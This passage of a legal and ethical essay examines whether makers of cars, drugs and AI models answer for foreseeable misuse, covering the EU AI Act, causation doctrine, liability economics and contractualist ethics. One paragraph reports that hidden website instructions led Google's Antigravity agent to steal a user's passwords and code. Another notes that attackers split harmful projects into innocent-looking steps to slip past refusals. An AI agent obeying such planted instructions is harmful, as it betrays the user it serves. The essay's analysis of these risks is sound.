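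### Systems without a single purpose

The AI Act defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, as stated in the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for software that sorts job applications. But a general-purpose model can write letters, check code and answer medical questions, and its maker sells it for almost anything customers want, so hardly any use falls outside its purpose. Makers therefore publish usage policies that forbid certain uses, but this lets them decide what counts as misuse.

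Providers have a reason to forbid many uses. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some were ruling out high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to the EU AI Act. A CEE Legal Matters article with the same title gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but someone at a customer's company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That company has changed the system's purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

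The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this strategy much harder. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or sales material promote it. Predictable uses that a provider might have called misuse would count as intended, and the whole system would be classified as high-risk.

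The guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. A clear exclusion will still help providers somewhat. When a customer turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help that customer comply with the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

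Agents make the purpose even harder to determine, because a user can give the same agent access to a calendar one day and a payment system the next. The misuser may also be someone other than the user. In one case that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's Antigravity agent followed them and stole its user's passwords and code. The definition's reference to interaction with other systems may well cover such attacks, but Article 9 applies only if the agent is high-risk, and many agents are not.

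The Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", whatever the model's intended purpose. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. A voluntary code of practice explains how, and its signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories cannot dismiss these as merely conceivable. They must test what the model can do, including when it has tools and can act over long periods, and leave a safety margin for what the tests may miss.

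This is a better way to decide what is foreseeable for a general-purpose model than relying on its stated purpose, because capabilities can be tested and the maker can state any purpose it likes. It is still far from complete. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, but an attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. Less capable models also fall outside these duties, even though people can misuse them too.

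### Which duties apply now

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The table combines the dates in the European Commission's draft guidelines, the new directive, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
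| Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 9 for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 9 for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. Eight of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and a ninth, on "nudification" apps, took effect on 2 December 2026. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The older liability rules still cover products already on the market.

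Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have little official guidance on how thoroughly they must look for misuse.

Until December 2027, a company that sells software for sorting job applications has no duty under Article 9 to consider how recruiters might misuse it. The new directive usually won't help rejected applicants either, because it compensates people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. For now, they have to rely on discrimination and data-protection law.

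## Whether the misuser's own choice relieves the maker

Even when a maker can foresee a misuse, somebody else usually has to commit it. A driver decides to look at a phone, or an attacker decides to break into a hospital's computers. This is an *intervening choice*, a free act by another person that comes between the maker's act and the harm. Companies often cite such choices in their defense. Tesla did so over the Autopilot crashes, and when the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, the company answered that he had misused ChatGPT.

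The misuser's own choice does not relieve the maker under the net-harm standard, which counts every death regardless of who chose the act that led to it. A model that finds software flaws protects hospitals only if defenders choose to repair those flaws. If its maker takes credit for the good that users freely do, it must also count the harm they freely do. But the foreseeable-misuse standard places a duty on the maker because of what other people may do, so anyone applying it must answer the objection that the misuser's choice relieves the maker.

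Whether the misuser's choice relieves the maker may differ for a driver who stops watching the road and hits a pedestrian, a person who crushes a painkiller and injects it, and an attacker who uses an AI model against a hospital.

### The free act as a new cause

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They studied how judges and ordinary people pick out one cause of an event from its many conditions. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a stranger pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. There would have been no fire without the cigarette, but most people would say the stranger burned down the forest.

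*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, quotes the rule that Hart and Honoré drew from such cases. A second person's act normally relieves the first of responsibility if the act is "free, deliberate, and informed", the second person means to exploit the situation, and the two are not working together. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds good support in experimental psychology for the idea that people treat voluntary human actions as special when they look for causes.

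The attacker fits the rule exactly, but the careless driver does not, because the driver never meant to hit anyone. For the person who injects a painkiller, the closest precedent is *Kennedy (No 2)*, a 2007 case in which a dealer handed a man a syringe of heroin, and the man injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the dealer had not caused the death, because the man was an informed adult who had decided to inject the drug.

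Applied to products, the rule would relieve makers of responsibility for malicious misuse, which can do the most damage, but not for careless misuse. It also assumes that a choice is either free or not. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that an addict craving the next dose is a strange example of free choice.

### Free choices that anyone could expect

English courts do not apply the rule consistently. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover as he slept. He lived for many months in constant pain, then asked doctors in Belgium to end his life, and they lawfully did. Both he and the doctors made careful, informed decisions. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that his free choice did not prevent a jury from finding that the attacker had caused his death, provided that his suicide was reasonably foreseeable. The jury did not convict her of murder.

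The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different test, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* uses to explain such cases. The more predictable the second person's act, the less it weakens the link between the first person and the result, even if the act was voluntary. Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person prompted the act. If it took an extreme provocation, the person who provided it is much of the explanation, but if a trivial prompt was enough, the explanation is mainly the second person's character.

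A car that steers itself well for hours strongly encourages almost anyone to stop paying attention, so the maker is partly responsible for the driver's lapse. An opioid also helps create the craving that leads someone to misuse it, although this is less true of a person who crushes a tablet at a party to try it for the first time. For the attacker, Feinberg's two considerations support different conclusions. Attacks are entirely expectable, but an AI model that provides the means does little to make anyone want to attack a hospital.

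Responsibility also need not pass from one person to the other. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. Stringer tells Omar, believing there is an 80% chance that this will lead to Mouzone's death, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired a gun himself with the same intention and the same chance of success. Omar is also fully to blame, since the two do not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between them.

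Makers rarely want the misuse, so they are not in Stringer's position. But Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong can also be to blame for it, though to a lesser degree. A maker that leaves out an obvious safeguard reasonably fits that description. It is less to blame because it did not intend the misuse, and the attacker's guilt does not reduce its blame any further.

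### Doing, allowing and enabling

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, gives little weight to the fact that the misuser chose to do harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* summarises the view as recognising no morally significant difference between doing something and allowing it to happen. On this view, a predictable crime is something to plan for, like a predictable flood. A consequentialist still has reason to blame and punish criminals, since punishment deters some of them, but blaming the attacker does not make an unprotected model safer.

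Bernard Williams attacked this way of thinking in a 1973 essay. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* describes his main example. Jim arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty people shot. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a man called Pedro will kill all twenty. Utilitarianism implies that Jim would be responsible for the twenty deaths if he refused, because he could have prevented most of them. Williams called this *negative responsibility*.

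Williams accepted that the deaths would in some sense result from Jim's refusal, but denied that Jim would have made them happen. Describing Jim as acting on the world through Pedro ignores that Pedro has his own aims and acts on them. Williams still thought that Jim probably should shoot. He objected to utilitarianism because it makes the answer obvious and treats a person's own actions as just one more way of affecting the total.

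This gives makers less protection than it might seem to. Jim's refusal gives Pedro nothing he did not already have, whereas a company that sells a model capable of breaking into computers gives attackers a tool. Philosophers call this *enabling* harm and usually distinguish it from both doing harm and merely allowing it. Many think enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it, but the enabler has still acted and cannot say, as a bystander could, that the harm would have happened in the same way without them.

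An AI company can sometimes argue that if it doesn't release a model, a less careful rival will release a similar one. Williams described a similar case, in which George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical weapons and knows that a keener man will take it if he declines. The utilitarian tells George to accept, but Williams thought the other man's readiness to do the work could not settle what George should do. A company that uses this argument treats its rival's free choice as a predictable fact, so it has no good reason to treat its users' choices differently.

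### Harm that the maker foresees but does not intend

The doctrine of *double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, allows some acts that a person knows will do harm. It usually has four conditions. The act must be permissible in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to that good, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. A doctor may therefore give a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, even if it might shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to stop the pain.

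Driver assistance passes the test of means. Inattention plays no part in how the system prevents crashes, and the maker's plan would work even better if every driver stayed alert. A flaw-finding model also passes, because its developer does not need anyone to attack a hospital. A drug company that set its sales targets by counting on purchases from people who abuse its painkiller would fail the test, because its plan would not work if the abuse stopped.

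Criminal courts also treat intended harm more severely. In *Field*, a man who hoped to inherit from his victim encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, intending him to die. The victim knew he was drinking whisky and chose to do so, but the Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends the result, arguing that someone who intends a death already has every reason not to act, however the death comes about.

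Under double effect, a maker that does not intend harm must still weigh the harm it foresees. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, writing about soldiers who endanger civilians, added that they must try to reduce that harm, even at some sacrifice to themselves. With this addition, the doctrine comes close to the foreseeable-misuse standard. A company could sell driver assistance, but it would have to include a safeguard that protects bystanders at modest cost. The same requirement would apply to an AI developer, whether the likely misuser is careless or malicious.

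### When the choice is the danger the maker had to guard against

CLIC's *Legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that a defendant in a negligence case who contributed to an injury may still escape liability if a new, independent event was significant enough to break the chain of causation. American law limits this defence. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, if the chance that someone will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime.

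New York's highest court applied this reasoning in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers working at a school stole chemicals from an unsecured storeroom and left them in some bushes, where an eight-year-old boy found them and was badly burned. The school board blamed the theft, but the court held that the board had a duty to secure the chemicals because children might take them, so the theft could not relieve the board of liability.

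The rule also works in the other direction. In the English case of *Hughes*, an unlicensed and uninsured man was driving carefully when a driver who had taken heroin swerved into him and died. Prosecutors charged the unlicensed man with causing the death, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had not legally caused it because nothing was wrong with his driving. In both cases the court compared the harm that occurred with the defendant's wrongdoing.

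Under section 449, a maker that negligently left out attention monitoring clearly cannot use a careless driver's inattention as a defense, since monitoring exists to guard against that inattention. The driver remains liable too, and a jury can divide the fault between them, as the jury did in the Florida Autopilot case.

The attacker is a harder case, because section 449 applies only once a court has found the defendant negligent and does not say when a maker must guard against crime. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 with a device made from fertiliser, the owner of the buildings sued its manufacturers, arguing that additives would have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing and that the bombers' acts broke the chain of causation. AI developers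 would find it hard to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, since they test their models for it and publish the results.

Courts are also reluctant to hold a maker liable when someone deliberately harms only themselves. American courts have traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant, such as a hospital or jail, had a duty to prevent it. A court that follows section 449 must first ask whether the maker had such a duty, and only then consider what the victim chose.

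### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way of assigning costs that does not depend on blame. He argued that accident law should keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible, while remaining fair. One way to do this is to make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, but no others.

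In the invented example, safeguard A saves 20 more lives a year than the system does without it. American transport regulators value a prevented death at more than $12 million, so these lives are worth over $240 million a year. If the safeguard costs $50 per car, the maker spends $50 million once to fit it to a million cars. Otherwise, a million drivers would have to concentrate harder on every journey, which would be tiring and which most would not manage. The maker can therefore clearly prevent harm from careless misuse with less burden than the drivers can.

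Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents. Developers choose the training data and safeguards, can spread the cost through their prices, and are often the only people who can find a fault in such a complex system. But Herbosch would hold users accountable when they understand the risk, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. On this view, a user's responsibility grows with their ability to make an informed decision, so a well-warned adult who crushes a tablet for fun would bear much more responsibility than someone already addicted.

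The attacker could avoid the harm at no cost by not attacking. But a rule that makes attackers pay has little effect on those whom the police cannot find or who have no money. The maker or the victim must then bear the cost, and the victim can sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply. A hospital can keep backups and install updates, perhaps for less than it would cost a developer to build a model that can find security flaws for defenders but never for criminals.

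### When the misuser cannot pay

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes the economic argument further than most lawyers would. He argues that sellers should generally pay for harm from misuse of their products, even intentional misuse, because only the designer can reduce the total harm from misuse. He compares this rule to workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. That gave employers a strong reason to put guards on their machines, and accident rates fell.

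Wentworth does not think such liability would drive useful products off the market. A seller whose product does far more good than harm can raise its prices, pay the victims and stay in business. His rule differs from the foreseeable-misuse standard because the seller would owe money even if it had taken every reasonable step. It is closer to enforcing the net-harm standard through prices, since a product that cost more in compensation than it was worth to its buyers would stop being sold.

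Critics objected that this ignores users' agency. One thought it absurd to charge a carmaker both when a woman dies because her car's badly made battery catches fire and when a man gets drunk and drives into a tree. Another pointed out that workers' compensation itself makes an exception for wilful misconduct. A single malicious attack can also cost more than the company is worth.

In reply, Wentworth said he would let the seller recover the money from anyone who did the damage on purpose. The misuser would then pay for small harms, and the seller would pay mainly when the damage exceeded what the misuser owned, as in a mass shooting. He thought a gun seller facing such bills would have to know its customers and insure the public against them, and that if it could not afford this, the product was too dangerous to sell. American law does nearly the opposite, since a 2005 federal statute protects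 gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

A critic asked whether, under this rule, Boeing should have gone bankrupt after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At $12.5 million for each of about 3,000 deaths, the bill would have been $37.5 billion, excluding property damage. Wentworth answered that aircraft are worth far more than that to the world, and that if this rule had been in place, airlines and manufacturers would already have had insurance and charged higher prices.

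This reply works only if the seller can collect enough of its product's value. Suppose an AI model brings $100 million in benefits and causes $30 million in harm, but its developer can collect only $20 million from customers. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would withdraw the model, and the world would lose a net $70 million. The problem is worst where the benefits go to people who are not customers, such as pedestrians whom a safer car doesn't hit, or where the software is free.

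Wentworth's rule also works poorly for harm that would have happened anyway. If someone uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent report that they would otherwise have written by hand, the chatbot's maker should owe only for the harm the chatbot added, because harm is measured against a baseline. But a court would struggle to calculate that amount. And if makers paid for all the harm, people might stop checking whether a report was genuine.

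One critic suggested listing the precautions a maker could reasonably take and holding it liable only if it omitted one that mattered. This is essentially the foreseeable-misuse standard. It works better for careless misuse and self-harm because it leaves users and victims some reason to take care. Wentworth's position is strongest for malicious attacks that could cause far more damage than any attacker could pay for, because the victims would otherwise probably bear the loss themselves. For these attacks, compulsory insurance up to a fixed limit would address much of his concern without threatening to bankrupt a developer over a single event.

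### What specialists in AI risk think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should be responsible for dealing with the risks of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

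For every risk, the experts scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users scored no higher than 3. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. The experts agreed particularly strongly that developers bear high responsibility for malicious use. Saeri and colleagues counted a score as a consensus only if at least 90% of the ratings fell within one point of the median and most experts chose the median itself.

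Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them. He thinks competition also gives developers little incentive to slow down, so laws and treaties may be necessary.

Some of the experts disagreed. One, commenting on discrimination by AI systems, thought users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers. This expert compared developers to knife makers and added that a determined criminal without a sharp knife would use a club. Another pointed out that most toxic content appears because users push a chatbot to produce it.

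The results are good evidence that experts expect developers to act, but they don't show whom the experts would blame after an attack. The experts rated responsibility for *addressing* a risk, which the study defined as a mix of obligation, ability and causal influence. A developer can score highly just because it has the skills to help. Attackers count as users, and it would be odd to rely on them to prevent attacks, so a low score for users doesn't mean the experts excused attackers.

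The sample may also lean towards concern about AI, since some experts nominated themselves and only about 4% of those who named an employer worked for a leading AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely a disagreement about values, which more data would not settle.

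## Whether lives saved can outweigh harm to a few

A maker that shares responsibility for foreseeable deaths may still have good reason to accept them. In the invented example, safeguard B saves 40 people but causes 60 others to die, and someone has to decide whether to choose on the numbers alone. Philosophers have mostly argued about such choices using examples of vaccines, drowning swimmers and trapped miners, but their arguments also apply to cars and software.

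### The case for adding up

If every life matters equally, 60 deaths are worse than 40. Suppose we can save only one of the two groups, and we pair each of the 40 with one of the 60, who has just as much to lose. Twenty people in the larger group are left unpaired. Anyone who still prefers to save the 40 seems to give those 20 lives no weight.

Another argument appeals to self-interest. If every road user is equally likely to be a victim, a system that cuts total deaths also cuts each person's own risk, so everyone has a selfish reason to want it. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism in this way, arguing that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average well-being.

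This argument is strong for any safety measure whose risks and benefits fall on the same people. If the measure later kills someone, its maker can truthfully say that the victim would have chosen it beforehand. The argument is weaker when people already know which group they are in. A pedestrian who never rides in a car does not have an equal chance of being a driver, and may see no reason to judge the measure as if they did.

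### Separate people, separate losses

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made the best-known objection to adding up benefits and harms across people. A person can sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians reason this way about a whole society, where one person may bear the pain while another gets the benefit. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He also thought that people who did not know their place in society would refuse Harsanyi's gamble and make sure the worst position was tolerable.

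Critics make the same objection to cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to judge safety rules. *So severe and close restraint* summarises their argument that adding up costs and benefits allows a policy to sacrifice some people's interests for the greater benefit of others, so nobody can justify the policy to everyone it affects.

In a 1977 article, John Taurek denied that numbers should count in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a lifeguard who has time to reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. Each swimmer stands to lose one life, and nobody suffers five deaths. On Taurek's view, the lifeguard may toss a coin, which gives every swimmer a 50% chance of being saved.

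Most people find Taurek's conclusion very hard to accept. Taurek allowed an exception for a coast guard that everyone on an island pays for, which could have a policy of saving the larger group because each islander would have wanted that policy before the emergency. Safety regulation is more like the coast guard than the lone lifeguard, so Taurek's argument counts less against it than it first appears to.

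The philosopher T. M. Scanlon took a middle position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, *contractualism*, an act is wrong if every principle that allows it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Each objection must be one person's own, so many people's small complaints cannot be added together to outweigh one person's large complaint.

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left to play. A utilitarian who counts every viewer's pleasure must admit that enough viewers would justify making Jones wait. Scanlon says that the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss would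 be comparable to his pain.

This view strongly protects people against products that hurt a few badly to entertain or save time for many, but it offers much less protection when there are lives on both sides. Scanlon argued that when one person faces the same loss as each of several others, the numbers can break the tie, so the lifeguard should save the five. By that reasoning, 60 deaths also outweigh 40. Someone who wants safeguard B anyway has to rely on the difference between creating a danger and failing to remove one.

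Comparing people one at a time also gives strange results when the losses are large but not quite equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example, based on Derek Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the largest individual complaint, but it is hard to believe that we should let the million suffer instead. Some contractualists reply that losses this close should count as equal, so that the number of people affected can decide the matter.

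### Frick's three vaccines

Scanlon's theory also seems to forbid too much. Scanlon noticed that building television transmitters predictably injures some workers, perhaps as badly as Jones was. If no amount of viewing pleasure can outweigh one such injury, it is unclear why anyone may build the transmitters. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) bases a solution on what each person could expect beforehand.

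*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths | Risk of death for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | None |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed | 1,000 | 0.1% for every child |
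| 3 | It fails for 1,000 known children with an unusual genotype, and the rest survive unharmed | 1,000 | 100% for those 1,000, none for the rest |

Frick begins with one child, whom Rüger calls Ann. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10 to her, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, and vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2.

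The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children, so vaccine 2 is best for each child considered separately. We can reach this conclusion without adding one child's gain to another's. About 1,000 children will die, but we can tell each child's family that we chose what was best for that child given everything we knew at the time.

We could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children who are certain to die if we choose vaccine 3. Those children would have lived if we had chosen vaccine 1, and each of them loses far more by dying than any other child would lose by having a paralysed leg. Frick therefore prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, although he prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1. A utilitarian who accepts the same values for life and health would treat vaccines 2 and 3 as equally good, since both lead to the same expected number of deaths.

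Frick distinguishes knowing that someone will die from knowing of a particular person that they will die. His theory is called *ex ante* contractualism because it judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. *Ex post* contractualism, which Scanlon originally held, gives full weight to the loss of whoever ends up worst off, so it rejects vaccine 2 as well. Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his view, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

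### Replies to Frick

Rüger objects that Frick's theory makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom vaccine 3 cannot help, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. Each child has a 0.1% risk as far as anyone knows, so Frick's theory allows the vaccine. If a technician recovers the names, the theory forbids it, although nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed.

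*Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026) makes a similar objection. In its example, every inhabitant of a place will lose a finger without a vaccine. The vaccine prevents this but kills the ten inhabitants who have a certain gene, and nobody knows who they are. If the population is large enough, the vaccine is still in each person's interest beforehand. Yet many people find it implausible that we may kill ten people to save the others' fingers.

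In Rüger's own example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot the one hostage whose box is not bulletproof, or shoot at the other 25, whom flying glass will permanently disfigure. On a scale where health is 10 and death is 0, disfigurement is 9.5. If we can see who is in the weak box, any contractualist will protect that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest. Under Frick's theory, we should then let one hostage die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury. Rüger thinks this is the kind of trade that contractualists set out to prevent.

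If ignorance could make a harmful product acceptable, its maker would have a reason not to find out whom it endangers. Frick partly addresses this by appealing to justifiable limits on what we must spend to find out, and he would allow a vaccine when identifying its victims would be very expensive. A car company therefore could not plead ignorance if it could have cheaply tested whether its sensors miss people in wheelchairs. But Rüger's objection still applies when nobody could identify the victims at any reasonable cost.

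Frick's theory can also favour known victims too much. A mine's owner can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on making the mine safer for 100 others, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but the trapped miner faces certain death and has the strongest individual claim, so Frick would rescue him. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save about 20 lives on average, yet the theory would still favour the rescue. Frick concedes that this goes too far and that the total loss of life must also count.

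Rüger objects that Frick appeals to utilitarianism whenever contractualism gives an unwelcome answer, and that contractualists of the other kind could do the same. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but the concession still matters because it means that even a leading opponent of adding up people's claims accepts that enough lives can outweigh the claims of a few.

### Victims who gain nothing

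Frick's argument is most convincing when everyone gains, as every child does from vaccine 2. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who do not gain. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by aircraft debris. About ten of them will be badly hurt, including Jeb, who loses an arm.

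Nobody can justify air travel to Jeb by telling him it was in his interest. An *ex ante* contractualist can only say that his risk was tiny, and that each traveller would lose more by giving up flying than Jeb lost by bearing the risk. An *ex post* contractualist compares Jeb's lost arm with a traveller's lost trip, and must forbid air travel unless Jeb can be satisfied in some other way.

Whether bystanders to driver assistance are like Jeb depends on whom the system saves. If it also brakes for pedestrians, it may save more of them than inattentive drivers kill, and then they gain along with the drivers. If almost all the people it saves are inside the car, pedestrians bear a new risk for somebody else's benefit. The national total does not show which is the case.

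AI models that find software flaws could similarly help some people and harm others. A large bank that repairs its software within hours benefits when a model finds a flaw. A small clinic with no technical staff may leave the same flaw unfixed for months while attackers learn how to use it. The clinic might then be worse off than before, even if the total number of successful attacks fell.

Air bags in cars are a case of *risk transfer*, in which total risk falls but risk to some identifiable group rises. Lomasky (2010), in *Sudden Impact*, written for a free-market think tank, puts their benefit at about two dozen lives saved for each life lost. But the deaths they caused were concentrated among the young, the old, the frail and short drivers. Lomasky argues that the American law requiring air bags therefore redistributed life expectancy from one group of citizens to another.

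The ratio of 24 to one is a strong reason to keep air bags, but it would have been a poor reason not to make them safer. In the late 1990s American regulators let carmakers fit less forceful air bags and allowed some owners to install an off switch. Both changes reduced the danger to the people most at risk while most drivers kept their protection.

### Why a lower total may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated car should be no more dangerous overall than a human driver, once there is a fair baseline for comparison, but they add further conditions. In one of their hypothetical examples, automated cars halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death is caused by an automated car rolling through a stop sign. They doubt that the public would accept either result.

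In the first example, the harm has shifted to a vulnerable group. In the second, perhaps no group is worse off, but the cars kill people by breaking a rule they could easily follow. Koopman and Widen argue that courts would not excuse a human driver for this because of a good record, just as saving 1,000 lives would not excuse a person for a homicide.

That comparison concerns the maker's conduct. Negligence is a reason to make the maker pay and repair the software, but it is only a weak reason to keep a much safer car off the road in the meantime.

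American regulators already focus more on particular dangers than on overall risk. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA orders recalls over a specific defect or a pattern of harm, and has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces risk overall. Tesla had to recall cars whose software rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and nobody had to prove that those cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

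Koopman and Widen illustrate risk transfer by quoting an example from Goodall, who studied Autopilot's crash rates. An automated car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, even though it saved a net 900 lives. They also cite a group of experts who advised the European Commission in 2020 and whose first recommendation was that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The group also suggested that automated cars should adapt their driving to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

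Whether Goodall's car treats anyone unfairly depends on who the pedestrians are. Suppose a country has 300 million people, who all ride in cars the same amount and walk the same amount. The car cuts each person's yearly risk of death by three in a million. Pedestrians as a category are in more danger, but every person is safer overall, so Frick's argument for vaccine 2 applies. The European recommendation, read literally, would forbid a change that everyone had reason to want.

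Now suppose that all 100 extra deaths fall on one million people who never ride in cars, perhaps because of a disability. Each of them faces an added risk of 100 in a million, about 30 times the reduction in risk that each of the others gains. Each of them now has a much stronger complaint than anyone else, although the total number of deaths is the same. Real pedestrians are between these two cases. Most also ride in cars, but children, blind people and those who can't afford a car walk more than they ride.

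The recommendation is therefore most persuasive when a category consists of the same people every day. Koopman and Widen come close to this when they conclude that makers should minimise risk transfer in general and rule it out entirely for disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. They accept that this may limit how much safety the technology can provide.

They also point out that if a company sells immature cars so that the software can learn from its mistakes, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of future ones. This is a serious objection to selling cars that still drive worse than humans on the promise that they will improve, but it does not affect Kalra and Groves's proposal if the cars really are 10% safer from the first day.

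### The cost of giving every group a veto

A utilitarian will reply that a rule against raising anyone's risk can kill people. If Goodall's pedestrians could veto the car, 900 more people would die each year the veto lasted. The 1,000 car occupants who would die without the new car are also an identifiable group, and they could ask why the pedestrians' objection counts and theirs does not.

There is also no natural limit to the number of groups, since road users can be divided by age, height, district, time of day and means of transport. With enough divisions, almost any change to traffic, including a new bypass or a faster ambulance service, will make some group worse off. In a small group, a few extra crashes may also be due to chance, so a regulator who relied on them could block a safe system.

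The legal scholar Barbara Fried generalises this objection in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015). She argues that many of the principles contractualists have proposed are disguised forms of adding up harms and benefits across people. The others work only for a few unusual cases and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Driving to work, for example, puts strangers at some risk of death, and no driver can justify the trip by weighing its benefit to them against the death of the person they might hit.

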